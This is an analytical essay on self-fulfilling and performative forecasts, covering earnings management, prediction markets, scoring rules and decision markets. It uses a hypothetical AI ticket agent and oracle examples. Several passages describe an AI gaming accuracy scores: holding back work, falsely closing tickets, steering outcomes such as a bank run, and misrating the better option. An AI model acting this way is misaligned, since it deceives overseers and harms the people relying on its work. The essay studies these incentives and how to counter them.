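If the agent makes an honest forecast of 100 and stops when it reaches that number, this halves its average forecast error but reduces the company's total by four tickets a week. Lowering the forecast to 80 and stopping there removes nearly all of the remaining error but reduces the total by another 16 tickets a week.

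Even human forecasters who can't affect events choose to forecast the more predictable ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when they know the exact probability. A forecaster with an average of 0.09, for example, should skip every question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, because answering it would worsen their average in expectation. Those may well be the questions people most need forecasts for.

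An agent that chooses its own work can also make its forecast come true by picking predictable tasks. The ticket agent can fill its week with password resets, which take a known amount of time, and leave the unfamiliar faults for later. It might still close 100 tickets and forecast that number accurately. The manager would see the harm only by checking which customers were still waiting.

The agent can also change the count by marking a ticket as closed without solving the problem, or by splitting one complaint into three tickets and closing them all. Unlike stopping, this can raise the result as well as lower it, so it can make even an overstated forecast come true.

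### Profits that match the forecast

Companies that publish profit forecasts also produce the profits, and accounting researchers have spent decades studying whether companies adjust their reported profits to match their forecasts. They distinguish two methods. In real earnings management, a company changes what it does, such as cutting advertising to save money this quarter. In accrual-based earnings management, it changes only accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

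In 1999, Ron Kasznik published a study of managers who had forecast their company's annual earnings. Researchers can't observe manipulation directly, so they estimate what a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat any difference from the actual figure as "abnormal". *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports Kasznik's finding that companies whose earnings fell below their own forecasts had positive abnormal accruals. This suggests that managers had raised reported profits towards the forecast, which Kasznik attributed to fear of lawsuits and of losing credibility.

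Managers who had forecast too little profit did not push their profits down to match. They were twice as likely to revise the forecast as managers who had forecast too much. The ticket agent did the opposite, probably because the penalties differ. Investors punish a shortfall more than a surplus. An agent that is penalised equally for missing in either direction will move its result in whichever direction is easier, which for most work is down.

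#### What finance chiefs say they would give up

Accruals reveal little about how much real value managers would sacrifice to meet an earnings target. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives (a 10.4% response rate) and interviewed 20 more. To meet such a target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut discretionary spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value.

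One question described a project that would return 16%, above the company's 12% cost of capital, but would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts were expecting earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

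The project was equally valuable in every row, but executives were much less willing to accept it when it would turn a quarter that met expectations into one that missed them. The last row is harder to explain as steering toward the forecast, because a company earning $1.40 has missed it with or without the project. The researchers had expected more executives to accept the project in that case.

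The $1.90 was the analysts' forecast, not the company's own, though about 81% of the companies gave analysts some guidance. Those that did were more likely to turn down projects that would make them miss the forecast. Many finance chiefs also said they guided analysts to a number below their internal target, so they understated the forecast and then steered towards it. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and only a small, self-selected share of the people surveyed responded. Graham and colleagues argue that executives had no obvious reason to invent such behaviour, and that the true figures may be higher.

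#### The dispute over the evidence

Companies that adjust profits to land near a forecast might adjust them just as much if they didn't forecast. Call and colleagues compared companies that issued quarterly forecasts with similar companies that issued none. The forecasting companies had smaller abnormal accruals, a common measure of profit adjustment, and regular forecasters had smaller ones than occasional forecasters. In a side test, companies that issued only annual forecasts, the kind Kasznik had studied, showed no difference in abnormal accruals from similar companies that didn't issue them.

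The two results are compatible. Kasznik's evidence concerns companies that were falling short, while Call and colleagues averaged over all companies, whether or not they were falling short. A company without a forecast of its own may also be trying to meet an analyst's. And a manager who can issue a new forecast has less need to change the reported profits. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that managers relied less on accruals and more on guiding expectations after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

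Abnormal accruals may not measure manipulation at all. The accounting scholar Ray Ball argued in 2013 that these studies imply an implausible amount of manipulation, and that it makes little sense that academics could detect with public data what auditors miss with far better information. In *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) take this criticism seriously and propose a different test, based on the fact that managed profits have to reverse. If a company understates its bad debts by $10 this year, next year's profit will be $10 lower, and the reversal will appear in its accruals. If it cuts useful advertising instead, it will lose sales later, and the reversal will appear in its cash.

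They applied this to companies that reported small profit increases with no growth in sales. The pattern of reversals fitted a mixture of about 35% real management and 65% accrual management. For companies that had just met or beaten a quarterly forecast, they found only accrual management. This fits poorly with the survey, in which executives said they preferred real actions to accounting ones. Executives may have been readier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the books, particularly soon after the scandals. It is also hard to change a company's operations in the last few weeks of a quarter. The evidence that some companies steer profits towards forecasts is fairly strong, but researchers have not agreed on how much.

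### Betting on results one can change

A prediction market sells a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price works as a probability forecast. Companies including Google and Hewlett-Packard have run such markets among their employees, who can often affect the events they bet on.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who trade on whether a project will meet its deadline. An employee who thinks the price is too low buys the contract and then has a reason to help the project, while one who thinks the price is too high bets against the project and has a reason to hinder it. Helping or hindering the project has a cost to the trader, which rises faster the more they do it.

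If two traders are equally cautious about risk, each pushes until the cost of pushing slightly harder is proportional to the gap between their own probability and the price. Suppose the price is 20%, the optimist's probability is 33% and the pessimist's is 11%, so the gaps are 13 and 9 points. If the cost grows with the square of the effort, the optimist pushes about one and a half times as hard as the pessimist. Much of their effort cancels out and is wasted, and the rest slightly raises the project's chances. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist pushes harder. Betting in this model therefore moves the event's probability towards 50%, while an accuracy score gives a lone forecaster a reason to move it away from 50%.

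Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much interference occurs. Their model assumes that traders know about each other's opportunities to interfere. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) drops part of that assumption by allowing for people who influence the outcome but may or may not be trading on it.

#### Paying forecasters not to do harm

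Some bets reward acts that the organiser strongly wants to prevent. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the examples of a market on terrorist attacks, which could reward terrorism, and a company market on a product launch, which could reward sabotage. The paper identifies which proper scoring rules are "principal-aligned", meaning that a forecaster never gains by making the outcome worse for the organiser (the principal).

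The simplest case is a yes-or-no task that the principal wants done. Under the Brier score alone, an honest agent that succeeds with probability p expects a reward of −p(1 − p). This falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5, so in that range the agent can gain by making failure more likely. If the principal adds one point for success, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p from 0 to 1 and removes that incentive.

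Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can, in the worst case, cost about n times as much as one that ignores the risk of forecasters causing harm. A likely reason is that each forecaster who could do harm needs a personal stake in the good outcome, and splitting one stake among ten people leaves each with a tenth of the deterrent.

#### The Paris temperature bets

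In April 2026, the French weather agency Météo-France suspected that someone had tampered with a thermometer to win bets. Users of Polymarket, an online prediction market, could bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the airport's readings rose sharply and quickly fell again, DL News reported. On 15 April, the airport's reading was suddenly higher than any other in Paris, and an anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22°C collected $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

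Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month. Technicians inspected the station, and Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police that cited physical findings on one of its instruments. Meteorologists concluded that the temperature rise could not have been natural, and the authorities opened an investigation. The winning bet alone doesn't show who touched the sensor.

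If the agency is right, the bet correctly predicted the sensor's reading but not the actual weather. Nobody could have warmed Paris for $21,398, but warming one instrument costs almost nothing. The ticket agent faces a similar difference in effort when it can mark a ticket as closed in a second but would need an hour to solve the problem.

### Agents built to avoid surprise

According to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to keep surprise low over time. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a creature's internal model assigned to what it observes, which is also a forecaster's penalty under the logarithmic score. A creature can reduce surprise by revising its model or by changing the world to match what the model predicts.

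*SMiRL* (Berseth et al., 2021) trained game-playing agents on a related principle. An agent earned more reward when its current situation was more probable under a statistical model of the situations it had already met. Agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and to avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom without any reward for the game's score.

In these games, doing nothing leads to unfamiliar situations. If a Tetris player does nothing, for example, the blocks pile up into arrangements it has not seen before, so keeping the board familiar requires skill. A support queue is partly similar, since an agent that ignored it would soon face an unfamiliar backlog. But if the agent could switch off the form customers use to send requests, it could make the queue more predictable than it could by answering them, because no new requests would arrive.

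In philosophy and neuroscience, the dark-room problem is that creatures that only want to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, but real creatures don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. Humans have evolved to expect food, warmth and company, so the hunger a person would feel after staying in the room counts as surprising.

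The reply explains why people leave the room, but only by counting their needs among their expectations. For an engineer, building in such an expectation is close to writing a second goal. A designer could give the ticket agent a fixed expectation that customers get answers. An empty queue would then contradict that expectation, and the agent would try to correct it. The expectation would function as a reward for closing tickets, and the agent could no longer revise it in response to evidence, as an honest forecaster must.

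Another reply is that an agent trying to minimize surprise over a long period will explore now in order to predict better later. But this gives it no reason to leave a room that it already understands and that will never change.

### Whether a good planner should make its forecast come true

People often want a competent person to make their own forecasts come true. A builder who says a roof will be finished by Friday, and then works late on Thursday because of rain, has acted to make the forecast true, and the customer is unlikely to complain. On this view, the ticket agent that forecasts 80 closed tickets and stops at 80 is just being reliable.

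Whether its "80" is a forecast at all depends on an old dispute in decision theory. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that people can't coherently assign probabilities to their own options while deciding among them. To deliberate, they have to treat each option as open. But if they are certain they will choose the best option, then once they see which it is, the others have no chance of happening and stop being options.

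Another argument for Levi's position starts from the idea that a person's probability for an event is the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose the ticket agent is deciding whether to stop at 80, and someone offers it a bet that pays if it stops there. The bet gives the agent a reason to stop, so the odds it accepts no longer measure what it believed beforehand. An accuracy score is a bet of this kind, because a manager who scores the agent's forecast of its own choice gives it a stake in that choice.

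The decision theorist James Joyce replied that people can have beliefs about what they are about to choose. Such beliefs are unusual because the decision makes them true, so they needn't rest on evidence about the person's past behavior. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek examined and rejected the main arguments for Levi's thesis. He answered the betting argument by saying that difficulty measuring a belief with bets doesn't show that the belief is missing. Someone reading a menu can be 90% sure of ordering the fish, even if a large enough bet would make them order the soup.

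On either view, the agent that stops at 80 is not lying, and its being correct does not show that 80 was a good place to stop. The views differ on what kind of statement "I will stop at 80" is. If Levi is right, it states a decision, and the agent can forecast only what is not up to it, such as whether the queue will contain 80 tickets that it is able to close. An accuracy score then mostly rewards the agent for keeping to its decision. If Joyce and Hájek are right, the agent is honestly reporting a belief about its own conduct, and the belief turns out to be correct.

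Suppose an agent could close 100 tickets in a week but forecasts 80 and stops there. Whether this hurts the company depends on why the agent chose 80. If engineers have to check every closed ticket and can manage only 80 a week, stopping at 80 serves the company well, even when the agent could easily close more. If nobody needs the number to be 80 and the agent picked it because it was safe, the company loses 20 closed tickets so that the agent can get a good forecasting score.

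The two agents make the same forecast and get the same result, but they would respond differently if circumstances changed. Suppose it is Thursday evening, 80 tickets are closed, and the engineers say they can check 20 more. An agent that was planning around the engineers' capacity revises its forecast and keeps closing tickets, much as the managers in Kasznik's study revised forecasts that had proved too low. An agent that is protecting its accuracy stops, unless the manager scores the revised forecast instead of Monday's.

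A manager who doesn't know which agent is at work could ask for a forecast only in some weeks, chosen at random. If the agent closes about 100 tickets in weeks without a forecast and 80 in weeks with one, being scored on the forecast is reducing how much it does. Equal counts would be less informative, because an agent that learned in training to stop early may do so whether or not anyone asks for a forecast.

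## Forecasts that change the outcome by being announced

A forecaster who does none of the work can still change the result if other people act on the forecast. Suppose a support manager posts a forecast of how many tickets the team will close, and engineers from other departments come to help when the number looks achievable. The team then closes more tickets than it would have without the forecast. Researchers call a forecast that changes its own outcome "performative".

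*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. A traffic service's forecast is self-defeating in the same way when it predicts an empty road and sends drivers onto it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A website that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

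In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to this argument. They proved that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, there is at least one forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the outcome is counted. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

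The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will find it or gain by reporting it.

### Retraining until the forecast is right

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In its framework, using a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, results in a data distribution D(θ). For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

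A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model when each is measured on the data that its own use would produce. The bank can check for stability fairly easily by collecting current data and seeing whether retraining would change the model, but to check for optimality it would need to know how borrowers would have responded to models it never used.

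According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model can achieve a low loss by learning (fitting current data better) or by steering (moving the data to where prediction is easier). They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in its data contradicts it, although another model might have a lower loss.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

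ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Retraining works if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

For example, a traffic service's model might have one parameter, θ, the delay in minutes that it forecasts for a road. Forecasts of longer delays deter drivers, so the average delay is 30 − εθ. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Each retraining sets the forecast to the average delay that the previous forecast caused. If ε is 0.5, a first forecast of 0 leads to 30, then 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and the forecasts approach 20. If ε is 1.2, a forecast of about 13.6 minutes would still be correct, but retraining moves the forecasts away from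 it. Starting from 13, they go to 14.4, 12.7, 14.7 and 12.3, and the swings keep growing.

Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on real credit data, in which loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to look safer. The model settled after a few rounds of retraining when applicants could change little, but not when they could change a lot.

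If the forecast changes only the average delay and not how much delays vary from day to day, the stable traffic forecast is also optimal. The service can't make the road more predictable, so it gains nothing from steering. But a forecast that changes the probability of a yes-or-no event also changes how hard that event is to predict.

### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose the manager now posts the probability, f, that the support team will close at least 100 tickets by Friday. The forecaster does not work on the queue. Engineers from other departments help more when success looks likelier, so the true probability is

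p = 0.4 + 0.4f.

A forecast of 0 leaves the team with a 40% chance, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 80%. An honest forecast must equal the probability it produces, so f = 0.4 + 0.4f. The only solution is f = 2/3, so any other forecast is wrong once the manager has posted it.

As before, the expected Brier loss is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), but p now depends on f. Substituting 0.4 + 0.4f for p and simplifying gives

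expected loss = 0.2 + 0.2(1 − f)².

| Forecast posted | True probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Uncertainty of the event | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

A forecaster gets the best score by declaring success certain when the true chance is 80%. The false report worsens the score by 0.04 because it is inaccurate, but improves it by 0.062 because it makes the event easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems that only answer questions, points out that such attempts to make the world more predictable can be dangerous even when they don't end in a self-fulfilling forecast. The forecast of certain success is an example, since the true chance is still only 80%.

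Whether a model learns to report 2/3 or 1 depends on how the developer trains it. One method moves each forecast closer to the observed outcome, as if the forecast had not affected it. A forecast of 1 then falls towards 0.8, the probability it produces. A forecast of 0.8 in turn produces a probability of 0.72, and continued training brings the forecast down to 2/3. Reinforcement learning favours whichever forecast scores best, which leads to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the result depends on whether the training signal includes the forecast's effect on the outcome.

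*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm learning from a stream of data converges to performative stability if its average regret shrinks to zero. Regret is how much worse the algorithm did than the best single model would have done on the same data. Many ordinary training methods may therefore end near an honest forecast, even though a false one would score better.

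### How large the error can be

The ticket example is not a rare exception. Let s be the rise in the true probability for each unit rise in the forecast, which is 0.4 in the example. At the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1,

f − p = s(f − ½).

The best forecast is therefore honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point when the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses.

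Under the Brier score, the best forecast's error is at most the largest value of s multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. For the forecast of 100% in the ticket example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which equals the actual gap between the forecast and the true 80%. If s stays below 1, the distance from the best forecast to the fixed point is at most s/(1 − s) times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 33 points, which also equals the actual distance.

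With more outcomes, the errors are usually well below the maximum that the forecaster's influence alone would allow, but they are still large. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome did.

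#### Formulas that come close to honesty

For a yes-or-no event, a principal who knows an upper limit on s can choose a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. In the ticket example, such a rule can reduce the error to one percentage point, so that the forecaster does best by reporting 68.3% when the true chance is 67.3%.

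But under that rule, the penalty for a small misstatement is almost 800 times as large when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%. A model trained this way might learn very little about forecasting near 50%, and a human forecaster would have cents at stake on some questions and large sums on others. Every rule that achieves such accuracy has this problem, which worsens exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

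With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even if the principal knows the limit on the forecast's influence. The proof uses a case where misreporting in one direction moves the true probabilities in another. For instance, overstating the chance that a committee postpones a vote might change the odds between passing and failing. Better scoring rules therefore help only with yes-or-no questions, and even then they involve a trade-off.

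Boeken and colleagues make no assumption about how strongly people respond to a forecast, and find that ordinary scoring rules fail even for yes-or-no events. In their proof, people respond in a way that makes the event hard to predict after a correct forecast and easy to predict after a particular false one. For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening unless the forecaster reports 20%, in which case people take precautions that cut the chance to 10%. The only correct forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Reporting 20% is wrong by ten percentage points but has an expected loss of 0.10.

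### Audits and repeated outcomes

A principal who has more information than one forecast and one outcome can do better. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misstatements, and a fine for those it catches. The ticket example fits one of Chan's models, in which the true probability moves towards the forecast.

If the expected fine is half the squared error, the forecaster's best report falls from 100% to 76%. A fine four times as large lowers it to 70%, and one ten times as large to 68%. However large the fine, the best report stays above the honest 67%. When the error is very small, the expected fine is proportional to its square, while the gain from a more predictable event is proportional to the error itself, so a slight exaggeration always leaves the forecaster better off.

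Chan proposes to stop paying for accuracy. If the forecaster receives a fixed salary and can lose money only through an audit, an honest forecast is best. But the auditor must have some idea of what an honest forecast would have been, a difficulty Chan acknowledges. Chan also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer could apply a penalty during training, so the auditor's lack of knowledge seems the harder problem.

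Chan also treats the honest forecast as the probability the outcome would have had without any announcement. In the drift model this probability equals the fixed point, but in Chan's other model extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home. If the candidate would have had a 90% chance without a forecast, announcing 90% lowers that chance to about 64%. A forecaster who announced 90% would pass Chan's audit but mislead anyone who relied on the number.

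Boeken and colleagues instead remove p(1 − p), the part of the Brier loss that rewards predictability. If the principal could score (f − p)² alone, which statisticians call the divergence, any correct forecast would score zero and any false one would score worse. The principal doesn't know p, but can estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes. With n outcomes, of which a share m were successes, the estimate is

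(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

It requires at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose the manager posts one forecast for two support teams whose results don't affect each other. The penalty is (1 − f)² if both teams reach 100 tickets, f² − f if only one does, and f² if neither does. The expected penalty is exactly (f − p)².

In the ticket example, a forecast of 1 is penalized only if both teams fail. That has a 4% chance and the penalty is one point, so the average penalty is 0.04. A forecast of 2/3 has an average penalty of zero, so the honest forecast now does better. Two outcomes give a very noisy estimate, but the noise doesn't change which forecast is best on average.

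This method can't help with an event that happens only once, such as a particular election. It also works only if a correct forecast exists.

### Forecasts that cannot be correct

Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster predicting whether Covid-19 cases will surge. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it the surge always comes. A forecast of 90% therefore leads to no surge, and a forecast of 10% leads to one. Every possible forecast is wrong, because the response jumps at 50% and the line in Simon's square skips over the diagonal, where forecast and outcome would match.

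Retraining can't fix this. In an almost identical example from Perdomo and colleagues, the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A more gradual policy would fix the problem. If distancing became steadily stricter as the forecast f rose, so that the chance of a surge was 1 − f, a forecast of 50% would be correct. The forecaster could also give separate forecasts for what happens with distancing and without it.

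*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. This result depends on the standard of accuracy. The proof builds on outcome indistinguishability, which requires only that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. For example, a forecaster might alternate between giving a 49% and a 51% chance of a surge in many similar epidemics. Each forecast is badly wrong, but surges follow half of them, so the forecasts pass a test that treats them all as "about 50%".

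Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. If a hospital stopped treating patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, most of them would die, making the predictions accurate.

### Choosing between several correct forecasts

When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the forecaster in effect chooses which future happens. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, a rush of customers withdrawing their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published.

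A forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the safer future. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a forecaster limited to forecasts that are correct once announced is indifferent between a probable run and a probable escape. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scoring rule never favours a fixed point that lies between others.

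Without that restriction, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%, which gives an expected loss of 0.054. The best low forecast, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. An AI with no preference for bank runs would therefore still cause one in order to lower its expected loss by 0.024.

Training that ignores the forecast's influence also selects a future, though not because that future scores better. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 50% and repeatedly replaces it with the observed frequency of runs, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast rises to 90%. Whether customers lose confidence in the bank therefore depends on the starting forecast. Scoring the estimated divergence also gives no reason to prefer one of the three correct forecasts, because all three have a divergence of zero.

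AI safety researchers have discussed this problem in connection with oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* presents it as a story and links it to "partial agency", the idea that a system may optimise for some effects of its output while ignoring others. A predictor of this kind would adjust its beliefs to fit the world without trying to change the world to match them. The newspaper's retraining works this way, so it never pushes forecasts towards causing a bank run to improve the score. A forecast can still cause one, because readers respond to it whether or not training takes their response into account.

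It is harder to judge how bad the chosen future could be. An AI that can't act directly could still make a prediction that leads people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong notes that people expect the world to be much the same with or without a prediction, because they assume that predictions change behaviour only a little. He thinks the risk depends on whether predictions of such strange behaviour are more self-confirming than ordinary ones, and on whether the AI can search widely enough to find them.

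The bank example supports the first concern, since the more harmful forecast also scores better. The second concern depends on the questions people ask, because an AI that can only answer with a probability between 0 and 1 has few options to search through, while one that writes a long report has far more.

### When the forecaster can also act

An agent that both forecasts an outcome and works toward it can influence that outcome through people's response to the forecast and through its own effort. Suppose the ticket agent does part of the team's work and, by holding back, can lower the chance of reaching 100 tickets by up to 40 percentage points. If the manager posts the forecast, the chance with full effort is 0.4 + 0.4f, as before. If the manager keeps the forecast sealed until Friday, the other engineers give their usual help and the chance with full effort is 60%. The table shows how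 the agent gets its best Brier score in each case.

| Who sees the forecast | Can the agent hold back work? | What scores best | Chance of 100 tickets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | No | Forecast 100% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Nobody until Friday | Yes | Hold back, forecast 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Everyone | Yes | Forecast 0%, hold back | 0% | 0 |
| Nobody until Friday | No | Forecast 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

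Sealing the forecast stops the agent from discouraging the engineers, but the agent can still make failure likelier by working less. Taking away the agent's work instead prevents this, but the agent can still gain by exaggerating its forecast. With both kinds of influence, the agent stops exaggerating and predicts failure, which it can bring about by driving away help with the forecast and not working itself. The agent with neither kind of influence is the only one whose forecast is both honest and harmless, but it scores worst of the four.

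The ability to act also undermines the score based on estimated divergence, which assumes that the outcomes are independent and equally likely to be successes. Suppose the agent works for both support teams, forecasts a 50% chance for each, and then deliberately lets one reach 100 tickets and the other fall short. Its penalty is f² − f, or −0.25, which is lower than an honest forecaster's expected penalty of zero. The manager would see one success and one failure, which is consistent with the forecast.

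## Forecasting the result of each option before a choice is made

In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be right, because policymakers imposed social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge was above 50%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one that a surge is certain without distancing and one that there will be no surge with it. Researchers call these conditional forecasts, because each gives the outcome of one possible action. Policymakers then choose distancing, and no surge comes, as forecast. The other forecast is also correct, although it is never tested.

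Forecasting the result of each option works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists, when all one knows is which things influence which. In an epidemic, for example, the method would fail if people who heard a frightening forecast stayed at home whatever the policy was. It could also fail if policymakers acted on hospital reports that the forecaster hadn't seen, because their choice would then be evidence of how bad the epidemic was.

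The options must also be specific enough that a forecast can't influence how the chosen one is carried out. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can still influence what the diner orders at a restaurant, and therefore how the meal turns out, by predicting that the diner won't enjoy eating there.

### Calling the better option hopeless

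Suppose the support manager must choose between two plans for the week. Plan A automates refund requests and gives the team a 60% chance of closing 100 tickets. Plan B changes nothing and gives the team a 10% chance. A forecaster who does none of the work states a probability for each plan, and the manager chooses the plan with the higher forecast. The manager then uses the Brier score to grade only the forecast for that plan, since the other plan has no outcome to compare with its forecast.

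If the forecaster is honest about both options, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the forecaster calls A hopeless but honestly gives B a 10% chance, the manager chooses B and the expected loss is 0.09. The false forecast cuts the forecaster's expected loss by more than half but lowers the team's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

The manager is unlikely to find out, because the only false forecast was for a plan that nobody tried. Plan B succeeds about as often as the forecaster said it would, so a calibration check would show nothing wrong.

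Hudson's main example is a hospital's intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster gives only one number, the best-scoring number is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. Conditional forecasts would let the hospital compare the two treatments, but honest forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0.16, because survival with extra care is somewhat uncertain. The forecaster can lower the expected loss to 0.09 by falsely predicting a 95% chance of death with extra care and correctly predicting 90% without it. The hospital then withholds extra care, and 90% of these patients die.

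Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent a single forecaster from gaining from false forecasts when the principal always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier score, treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't reward success itself. Boeken and colleagues show that if the principal may choose by any method, an ordinary scoring rule can even reward a false forecast for the option taken.

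Forecasters may also have reasons to mislead that are unrelated to predictability. In a decision market, as Robin Hanson first proposed it in 1999, traders forecast the result of each option, the principal acts on the final forecasts, and the market cancels all bets on the options not taken. The market pays each trader according to how much they improve on the accuracy of the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance.

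An honest trader would lower only the solar forecast. The company would then choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also falsely claimed that wind was sure to lose money, the company would choose solar, and the trader would expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which analyzes how to pay for advice, notes that the limit applies when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome. One workaround it lists is to score forecasts on a proxy for the outcome, or on something measured before the decision. The support manager could try both plans on twenty old tickets and score both forecasts on the results. This works only to the extent that the old tickets resemble the coming week's.

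### Choosing at random

A principal can give every forecast some chance of being tested by occasionally taking an option that looks worse. Suppose the support manager takes the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. This alone does not remove the incentive to lie. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.23, while one who falsely calls A hopeless has an expected loss of 0.12, because the manager rarely tests that forecast.

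Chen and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the chance that the principal would take that option. The manager multiplies the loss on the rarely chosen plan by 20, which exactly offsets testing it only one time in 20. The forecaster's expected loss is then the sum of the losses on both plans, as if the manager had tried both. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, compared with 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 for calling A hopeless.

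The principal is like a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

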